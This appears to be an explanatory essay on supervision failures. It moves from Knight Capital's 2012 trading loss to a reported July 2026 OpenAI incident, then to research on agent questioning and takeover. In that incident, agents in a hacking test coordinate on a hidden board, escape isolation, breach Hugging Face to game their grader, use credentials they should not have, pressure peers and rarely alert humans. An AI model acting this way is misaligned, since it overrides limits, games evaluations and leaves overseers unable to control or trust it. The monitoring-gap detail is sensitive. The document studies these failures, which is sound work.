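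By the end, the router had turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

Knight lost $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, or about $10.2 million a minute. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) gave an earlier, lower figure, equal to about $9.8 million a minute. Both rates are only averages. The pace of trading varied, and the final loss depended on the price Knight could get for the shares. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount.

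Knight could not simply undo the trades. The SEC lets firms cancel some mistaken trades, but it had become stricter after a sudden market crash in May 2010 and refused Knight's request for an exemption, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). If the trades had been easy to reverse, the 45 minutes it took to find the fault would have cost Knight much less.

### The repair that spread the fault

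Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This brought Power Peg back on those servers too, and more incoming orders set it off. Kitchen Soap defends the staff for trying this. It was a reasonable guess, since the new code had gone live that morning and engineers often go back to the previous version when a system goes wrong just after an update.

The SEC does not estimate how much the removal added to the loss. It also says the 212 orders arrived before the market opened, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the removal caused additional incoming orders to trigger the fault. Without a time for the removal, any link to the peak in trading at 9.58am is a guess.

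The same repair would have done little harm if staff had disconnected the router first. They could have removed the code, tried a test order, seen their mistake and put the code back. With the router still live, each wrong guess lost money, and this one also spread the fault. Diagnosing a fault on a running system lets engineers see the symptoms and keeps the service available to customers. That makes sense for a slow web page, where a few more minutes of trouble do little harm.

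### Nobody's job to disconnect it

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem. The SEC concluded that the team needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The team could attempt a repair, but Knight had no rule for how large a loss should make them stop trying and disconnect the system.

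Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, was at home that morning after a knee operation. Flanagan (2014), in *Lifetime Achievement*, reports that a colleague phoned with the news and Joyce's wife drove him to the office. His absence probably mattered little, because Knight was losing $10 million a minute, too fast to wait for a phone call and a car journey, and it had other managers. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, some employees and exchange officials sent those managers alarmed messages in the first minutes of trading.

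Knight's managers seem to have neither decided whether to disconnect the router nor let anyone else decide, but no published account shows whether anyone proposed disconnecting it or whether a manager refused. The managers may have frozen, disagreed or assumed the engineers would stop the software if necessary, while the engineers may have been waiting for the managers.

Knight was also less free to stop trading because it was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other people can trade. Fortune (2012) explained that market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error, whereas other high-speed traders can switch off at the first sign of trouble. Knight's problem was clearly a major error, but someone had to be willing to say so before knowing the cause.

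A repair that always seems nearly finished makes that harder. An engineer who expects to find the fault in two minutes can reasonably ask for two minutes, and then ask again. Each two-minute delay costs about $20 million on average, and without a limit set beforehand, there's no obvious point at which to refuse.

If a manager had disconnected the router at 9.40am, five minutes after the exchange's call, then at the average rate of loss Knight would have lost about $100 million instead of $460 million. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because trading started slowly and built up to its peak.

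Traders at other firms were baffled that Knight took so long to stop the trading. Several told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms typically have a single command that halts trading at once. Advanced Trading's *Was Knight's Disaster Caused By Lack of an Off Switch?* raised the possibility that Knight had no such command. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned, but did not find that Knight had no means of halting it.

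Outsiders' guesses about the software were also mixed. Themis Trading, which admitted it was guessing, wondered whether the program had confused buying with selling. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, a former bank technologist suggested that the program had failed to register completed trades, which is close to what the SEC later found.

### A limit that needs no order

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that should have made a quick decision unnecessary. The market access rule makes brokers with direct access to a stock market responsible for controlling the risks, even when a customer directs the trading. A broker must set limits in advance on how much money it can commit, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. Its controls must block orders that would exceed those limits, are obviously wrong, or duplicate earlier orders. Each year the chief executive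 must certify that the controls comply.

These limits cap the firm's exposure, the amount of money it has at stake. Some firms also use loss limits, which halt trading once losses reach a set amount. A manager sets either kind of limit before any crisis, and trading stops if the program reaches it. Trading can therefore stop before anyone understands the fault, and no manager has to risk being blamed for a needless halt. Automatic train protection works in the same way, braking a train that exceeds its speed limit. Someone still has to decide when to resume trading, but that decision can wait for a diagnosis.

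Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up that morning, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average, fast enough to pass the limit in less than a second. They grew more slowly at the opening, but an automatic limit would probably still have stopped the router within the first minute.

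Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been a simpler control. Only 212 orders went in and millions came out, so the fault would have been obvious long before anyone knew about Power Peg. A rule to pause any system when staff could not clear an alert would also have worked, provided somebody treated the emails as alerts.

One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses exceeded a limit. In October 2011 another desk lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading, and Knight changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after a trade. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the fault it had just seen, without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

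Knight's formal reviews had the same weakness. When the rule came in, compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The Australian railway's routine checks of its dead-man pedals also had this gap.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its plans for responding to incidents. By then, investors had rescued Knight with about $400 million, and a rival, Getco, had bought it.

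Kitchen Soap accepts that such a rule has to be flexible, but objects to judging controls by their outcomes. The rule requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, and the post argues that a firm's controls seem to meet both standards until an accident happens, and neither afterwards. A reader commented on the post that the SEC had told brokers well in advance to put limits at the point where orders reach the market. The reader has the better case here, because Knight had no automatic limit for the whole firm, so there is no need to judge whether it had set one at the right level.

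Choosing the limit is still difficult. One that is too low can shut a market maker down on a busy but normal day, just when its customers most want to trade. But even a loose firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped Knight's router after about three and a half minutes at the average rate. If Knight had lost about 7% on its unwanted positions, the same proportion as it actually lost, the morning would have cost it roughly $35 million.

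## OpenAI, July 2026: agents at work for days without human direction

Knight's managers knew within minutes that something was wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took more than a week to learn that its AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to try to find out how the test was marked.

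Most of what we know comes from two accounts that appeared on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

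### What staff saw and what they did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. It ran the test in isolated environments, where the agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other. Each agent received a task and a set of rules and then worked without a human, in some cases for days.

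OpenAI's staff were deliberately silent, like the surgeon in the chair in Baltimore. The surgeon could hear the patient, but the staff mostly had to rely on occasional alarms. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI does not say. |
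| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find that agents are using a message board. | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | An internal server has failed under heavy use by agents. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. | They open a security incident, take the server offline and replace it. |
| 7 July | Staff have closed the weakness they found. | Hacking tests restart. |
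| 17 July | Hugging Face has announced a break-in. | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | The security tool raises another alert. | Responders begin stopping the test about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to the break-in. | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running. |

The clearest chance to stop the agents came on 27 June, when the responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating, which should have been impossible. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to carry on or say who could have overruled it. One possible reason is that staff took an alarm as a sign that the test was working, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

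After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. They reached the internet on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. The next alert that OpenAI describes came eleven days later.

By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, but OpenAI had not ended it. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face four days later with questions, as a possible victim itself.

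### Why the leaders in July missed the earlier signals

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Its own responders had found the board a week earlier, and OpenAI barely explains why the leaders were still unaware of it.

Part of the answer is probably that the knowledge was spread across different people, and somebody had to put it together. A team saw something in May, the on-call staff saw more in June, and the leaders had to deal with a broken server in July. OpenAI now plans a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which suggests that no clear rule required staff to escalate them before.

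The July incident also looked like an ordinary security problem. Staff found the weakness, closed it, withdrew a shared password and told the software's maker. The weakness explained how the agents had taken over the server, but not why so many were trying or what they were telling each other. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several kinds of specialist. Knight's repair after its 2011 trading error was similarly narrow.

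OpenAI also wasn't using the evidence in these agents' chains of thought, the text in which models write out their reasoning as they work. The agents wrote openly about cheating, but the company had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on the agents its staff used for coding, not on research runs like these. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim needs some caution because it is easier to catch an incident after studying it, but the agents' openness about cheating makes it plausible.

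Training in emergency command might have helped the manager of Piper Alpha, who knew his platform was on fire, but it would have done little for OpenAI's leaders on 11 July, who didn't know there was an emergency. Their situation was closer to that of the Grenfell control room, where the television was switched off. But better monitoring alone might have produced another alarm that someone explained away, because the on-call staff in June had the most important facts and misjudged them.

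### Tasks that nobody could finish

Many of the agents had a task they could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. This is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because a model can sometimes reach a correct answer another way. Nobody intended to set impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited.

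The figures also don't show that an impossible task by itself led agents to use the board, because an agent that never finishes keeps running and has more time to come across it. OpenAI found that participation could rise with both the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning an agent did.

Either way, these agents had no safe way to stop, because stopping meant failing the task. Neither report describes a way for an agent to hand a task back as impossible and have that count as a good answer. A human employee with an impossible assignment can usually tell the boss so, and a sensible boss will be grateful.

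Training had also made the agents less likely to give up. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI later found cases in the research model's training in which an agent broke the bounds of its task and was rewarded for the result. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. The agents continued by default partly because OpenAI had taught them to, though it had not intended to teach them to continue by any means.

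OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that took a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Those elements were not rare, even if the combination was. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a common problem in training, and its agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks as intended. They held back because they wrongly believed that the marking software would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up. A supervisor who knew what the agents were doing could have told them that the task was broken and that they should stop.

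### How other agents took the supervisor's place

The main message board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a note where other agents might find it, asking for ideas. No human saw the note, but other agents did. Within three hours, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

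About ten hours after that first note, another agent arrived with the same task and a much higher limit on how much work it could do. The first agent decided that the new one could take over its research and sent it a full set of notes.

The newcomer called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI redacted. It noticed "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work, sending hundreds of assignments in all. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July, and about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to PHASEONE, often through another agent.

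Nobody had given PHASEONE any authority, but other agents followed it because it had a large budget, good notes and a plan. They may have taken its messages for instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to places where it had not allowed them to collaborate. An OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to the investigators, but examining it was outside their remit.

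The agents also adopted words for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO and STOP to block an action, and GO to approve one. A file's "owner" was the only agent supposed to change it.

In one case these conventions dealt with an absent supervisor rather well. A file that a team needed had disappeared, and its owner, an agent the investigators call B, did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. D looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and said it would hold off on making changes and keep watch. The agents had improvised a time-out and a succession rule, but they used them to help cheat on a test.

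Another agent misused the same idea. It announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead, treating their silence as consent even though they had too little time to respond. A third agent came across some credentials, found no HOLD on them on the board, and concluded that it was free to see what they would open. It relied on its peers for limits that OpenAI should have set.

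Peers could also overcome an agent's reluctance. EARLY was asked to end its run early so that the others could learn something about the marking. It still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its own chance, but agreed after others wrote "GO" and told it to make the sacrifice. Another agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. It decided to go ahead after a peer urged it to honour its commitment. The investigators couldn't establish how EARLY's attempt went, or confirm that KAM1196A carried out its experiment.

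The agents overwrote each other's work, confused each other's names and quarrelled. By the investigators' count, only about 3,800 of the agents' messages, roughly one in twenty, were mainly about coordination, while far more shared information or asked questions. The investigators also warn that the AI they used to read the records may have exaggerated how well the agents worked together.

### The agents that declined

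Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One summed up why it continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One saw another agent uploading harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious and decided not to take part. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using credentials it should not have had.

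A third agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. A peer vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the peer had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. An agent could evidently object to one kind of harm while taking part in another. One peer's objection was enough to stop the email, which makes it more striking that so few agents objected to the attack itself.

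The agents rarely considered alerting a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, for any sign of an agent considering it. They found between three and six real cases, and none of those agents went on to alert a person. One decided that reporting was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some agents instead raised their concerns only with other agents, on the board. One of them called for urgent containment there after it saw a private key in some logs.

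The software that searched the transcripts missed some examples of other behaviour, so the true number may be higher, but even several times as many would be very few. It is unclear whether an agent could have reached anyone, since those that considered it did not look for a way. The nurses in Baltimore knew that they could fetch the senior surgeon, but neither report mentions anyone giving these agents a similar instruction.

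### Ten days to stop everything

The alert on 19 July came at 12.03pm UTC, and responders began stopping the active tests at 5.37pm. In between, the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody at OpenAI connected the agents with Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

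On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

OpenAI had the authority to stop its models the whole time, but it had to find them first. The straggler on 29 July suggests it had no complete list of where its models were running. Waymo had a similar difficulty with its stranded cars in San Francisco. OpenAI says it is building a tool that can find and halt tests across the whole company.

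### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's report also sets out new rules for responding to alarms. Some were in use when the report came out on 26 August 2026, and others were still plans.

| Rule | Position on 26 August 2026 | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. | In use for training and testing the most advanced models, with wider coverage to follow | Staff might have known before the attack. |
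| Staff who are paged pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. | In use, as something OpenAI expects of staff | The run on 27 June might have stopped. |
| A protocol sets out who may pause work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. | Planned | Someone might have questioned the restart on 7 July. |
| Software ends a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. | Under development | Probably little, because staff did respond to the alerts. |

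In June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The new 30-minute rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause, and a responder who pauses a valuable experiment unnecessarily can cite the rule in their defense. The two-challenge rule protects a first officer in much the same way.

Pausing the tests within 30 minutes of an alert would have been soon enough in July. On 19 July, staff would have paused them about five hours earlier than they did, before most of that day's damage. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold to control across several of its systems. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the first notification to reach staff, so the whole process could take an hour, and a faster attack might not leave that long.

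Whether the rule leads to a pause depends on what the responder counts as a false alarm. The activity on 27 June was real, so the rule should have required a pause. But a responder who thought hacking was normal in a hacking test could have called the alarm false and let the run continue. OpenAI's planned list of serious behaviours would help, provided it explicitly includes communication between agents in separate tests.

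The rule also doesn't cover when to restart. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July, and the worst events followed the restart. Giving a named person the right to approve a restart would have helped only if that person had known about the message board. A simple addition would be to require that person to read every earlier alert about the same test.

Automatic termination is the only measure that deals directly with a supervisor who doesn't answer. It would help when an alert came while the responders were asleep, overloaded or out of reach. It probably would not have prevented this incident, because people answered the alerts but drew the wrong conclusions.

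Direction given in advance may matter more. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave its models the software and standing instructions that customers get with its coding agent, including instructions to stay within bounds. With these in place, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that setting clear limits at the start can partly replace a supervisor.

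### What the investigators were not asked

Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI. The questions covered the models, the test and what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff knew or why they let the tests continue. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the response to the alert on 19 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies.

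The account of the human side therefore rests on OpenAI alone. The company says its report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The report gives specific dates, some of them embarrassing to the company, which makes it more credible, but no outsider has published a check of who knew what.

The people who investigated the agents had six days at OpenAI's offices and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any important removals. They refused payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging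 other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR had described in an earlier post what an investigation of this kind could cover. Three of those topics are missing here: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

Most public criticism came in July, before OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the scope on the 29th, so it was about secrecy in general. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry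 could study them. It also mentioned alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

Wijk and colleagues answer much of the question raised in Fortune's article about how the model had justified its behaviour to itself. But neither report explains what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June when they advised against stopping the run, or whether anyone told the leaders who approved the restart ten days later.

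## What AI agents do when a human does not answer

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 rarely considered telling a human anything. In everyday office work, agents do ask questions, but problems arise when the person who should answer is busy or away. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) calculates what an agent should do in the following example. A procurement manager has given each of four agents a purchase to arrange. One agent has to choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time, but the manager forgot to say how long delivery may take.

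The agent can search earlier orders for the missing limit, or do work that doesn't depend on the limit, such as calculating each supplier's full price. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching in the meantime, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first. If it has no work left and searching is no longer worthwhile, it waits.

### When one agent should ask

The model divides time into equal periods, and the manager is free in each with a fixed probability. Each period of delay before the purchase is finished has a cost, as does each search, each notification to the manager and each answer from her. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

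Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the old orders contain the limit, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after five failures it has about a 2% chance.

Whether another search is worth it depends on what it would save. If the manager is free half the time, an answer takes two periods on average. With a cost of 1 for each period of delay and 1 for the answer itself, a successful search saves 3. The general rule is to search again if

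chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay ÷ chance that the human is free) > cost of a search.

If a search carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile if it has better than a one in 30 chance of working. An agent that has already sent its question should therefore keep searching whenever the manager is busy, until five searches have failed. How soon it should send the question depends on the penalty for interrupting her. It should ask immediately if that penalty is up to 1.5, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

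Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent reason to ask sooner. In one of their examples, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a single search settles whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one piece of work left should ask straight away, because the answer can arrive while it works. It should search only if the manager turns out to be busy. The manager then has to answer in 75% of cases instead of 50%, but the purchase costs less overall, so an agent that asks more questions is not necessarily worse.

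### Four agents and one manager

The manager can answer only one question per period, so each answer delays everyone else, which makes it hard to decide what to answer first. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent purchase, A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent one, B, whose answer probably is not. If these are the only two, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a third purchase, C, that only she can settle, she should start with B, because A's answer will probably turn up in the records in the meantime, leaving her free for C. No method that scores each question separately can get both cases right.

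Their rule accounts for purchases competing for the manager's attention. For each pair of purchases, it calculates how much more the two cost when they share one manager than when each has its own. If neither can progress without her, and a period of delay costs 4 for one and 1 for the other, she should answer the one with the higher delay cost first. If she is free half the time, the other waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2. The rule sums these added costs and chooses the next step with the lowest expected cost.

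In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this rule did on average 0.07% worse than the best possible policy. Always asking did 31% worse than the best policy, and 60% worse when the human was free only a quarter of the time. The rule needs a decent estimate of how often the human is free. When the estimate was too low by 0.2, the rule did 10% worse than the best policy in the worst case, and a version that ignored the other agents did slightly better on average.

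Wang and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, do the purchasing. A script played the manager and always gave the right answer. Each row of the table shows the average cost of a set of four purchases, taken over ten sets.

| Manager is free | Searching is | Rule that charges for attention | Same rule without the charge | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Cheap | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
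| Always | Expensive | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | Cheap | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | Expensive | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The manager's absence matters much more than the choice of rule. Even with the best rule, the purchases cost two and a half to three times as much when she was free a quarter of the time as when she was always free. The differences between rules are less certain than they appear in the table. Where searching was expensive and she was rarely free, the charge for attention saved 11% on average, with a standard deviation of 27% across the ten sets.

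The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 purchases, but the rule determined when they asked questions. The experiment therefore tests a way of scheduling questions, not the agents' judgement about when to ask them.

The model also assumes that the manager is as likely to be free after ten silent periods as after none, so the agent can learn nothing from her silence. In reality, if she is normally free a quarter of the time, ten busy periods in a row would happen by chance only about 6% of the time, and an agent might reasonably begin to suspect that she has gone home or fallen ill. The agents in the model can't suspect this or proceed on a best guess, though somebody in an emergency would need to do both.

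### Agents that carry on, and agents that get stuck

Without such a rule, what an agent does depends on its training and the software around it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that both give agents an incentive to proceed without the information, evidence or permission an action needs, which it calls compliance bias.

Part of their case is about how developers score agents. In one widely used test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. In another, an agent that takes extra steps to check may reach the step limit and score zero. Some tests give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. A developer who trains or selects agents by such scores will tend to get agents that guess. Training on human ratings adds to this because raters tend to prefer confident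 answers.

This explains why agents might proceed too readily, but not how often they do. User complaints are one source of evidence. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 6,623 cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect.

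| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have got on with the work | 81 | 1.2% |

On Reddit, reports of agents that failed to ask outnumbered reports of agents that asked needlessly by more than three to one. This doesn't show that failing to ask is more common, because users would be more likely to post about a deleted folder than a needless question. Mittal and colleagues tested this by asking 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered themselves. How often these users had encountered a failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

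The largest number in the table is more relevant to silence, because an agent that keeps running without making progress needs somebody to notice and stop it. In one user's account, an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A person watching would have ended this within minutes, but an unattended agent can continue until the money runs out. The failures that participants thought most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

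More people may be leaving agents unattended. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of how people use its coding agent. The share of interactions in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. These figures do not show whether the agent asked, waited or went ahead when it got no reply.

### When a human should take over

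A supervisor can also step in without being asked. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) try to work out when a supervisor should do so. In their model, either a human directs the project with the AI's help or the AI runs it alone. Human direction is more reliable but costs more. The best policy maximises the quality of the finished project plus the value of progress along the way, minus the running costs, the cost of each handover and a penalty for instability.

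Yan and colleagues argue that AI agents' errors come in clusters. They describe a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong place, although its earlier search had found the correct location. It later reported that part of the login setup was missing, although it had already looked at the code that contained it. They model this pattern with a Hawkes process, a statistical model also used for earthquakes and aftershocks. Errors occur at a base rate, and each error raises that rate before the effect fades. One kind of error can also trigger another, as when a false belief about a file leads to a wrong command.

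The model was fitted to records of coding sessions and tested on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors, to see whether real agents behave like this. Including earlier errors improved the model's predictions of when the next would occur. The gain was roughly equivalent to assigning each actual error a 20% higher probability, with a 90% interval from about 6% to 40%. A second dataset, from 950 test runs, also suggested that earlier errors help predict later ones.

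Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task could produce several errors independently. If one error does cause the next, a supervisor can take over briefly, correct the agent's mistaken beliefs and hand the work back, but if the task is simply too hard, the agent will go wrong again as soon as the supervisor leaves. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the first explanation, in which planting mistakes in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate, though the effect did not appear in versions that reasoned before answering. They also describe their analysis as exploratory and their labelling of errors as provisional.

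They then trained a supervising program in a simulation. It learned to take over more urgently after a run of errors, and to check less and hand back control as time passed without errors. It scored better than either leaving the AI in charge throughout or never handing over control.

How often the human directed the project depended heavily on the assumptions. In simulations that began with the AI in charge, the human directed it 46% of the time under the standard settings. This fell to 0.9% when each error had half the usual effect on later errors, and rose to 74% when each had one and a half times the usual effect. The cost of human direction mattered as much. Raising its fixed part from 75% to 125% of the standard figure cut the human's share from 76% to 14%, although the AI was no safer. A company that followed such a policy could leave an agent alone mainly because its staff were expensive.

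Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each error as it happens, is available to take over, and can stop errors from spreading by checking the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff did not see each error as it happened. The supervisor in the model sets only how urgently to take over, so the handover comes after a random delay. The policy is meant for a project that is gradually going wrong. Yan and colleagues say that it is not an emergency stop, and that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

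### Agents that outlive their supervisor

The supervisor that goes silent can also be an agent. An agent with a large job may start several helpers, give each a part of the work and combine the results. The helpers often run as separate programs, so they may keep running after the first agent crashes, finishes early or reaches its spending limit. A helper left running this way is an orphaned agent. It may finish its part and have nowhere to send the result, or keep waiting for an answer from the agent that ended. The human who assigned the job may not know the helper exists, because they dealt only with the first agent.

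Cancelling the first agent's permissions may not stop the orphaned helper. Many computer systems check permission only when a job starts, or issue a digital key that works until it expires. If a helper is deleting 10,000 old files and the human withdraws permission after the first 2,000, a system that checked only at the start will let it delete the other 8,000. Similarly, Waymo's stranded cars stayed in the road after the company suspended its service.

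Withdrawing permission has to interrupt work already under way. The system has to check that it still has permission before every action that matters, cancel queued actions, and pass the withdrawal on to every helper, including any started by other helpers. Interruption also has risks. A payroll run that stops halfway leaves some staff unpaid, so each job needs points at which it can safely stop, and somebody has to deal with the unfinished work.

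Another option is to give a helper permission that expires after a few minutes unless its supervisor renews it. This works like a train's dead-man pedal and has the same weakness. If a program renews the permission automatically, the renewal shows only that the program is running.

Who can stop an orphaned agent also depends on who owns the systems it uses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs every agent in a system can in principle reach them all, as long as it knows where they are. In a marketplace that several companies share under agreed rules, no single company can control all the agents. On the open internet there is no central authority. Even after an owner shuts down an orphaned purchasing agent, goods may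 still arrive if the agent had already asked a supplier's agent to ship them.

### Pausing, and asking someone else

When an agent needs an answer and the person who should give it does not reply, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to stop before the doubtful step and say exactly why. Their software blocks an action if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if the action needs approval that nobody has given. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would have to ask which Sarah, how much and for what reason.

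They tested this on 144 scenarios with seven model families. It blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the action was authorised. These results are preliminary, and roughly one hazardous action in ten still got through. The larger problem is that an agent working alone can get stuck after it pauses. If it can't confirm something, it can run one more check by itself. But a missing detail or approval has to come from a person, and if nobody replies, the agent waits. Waiting is usually better than acting rashly, but it would not have helped the ambulance in San Francisco.

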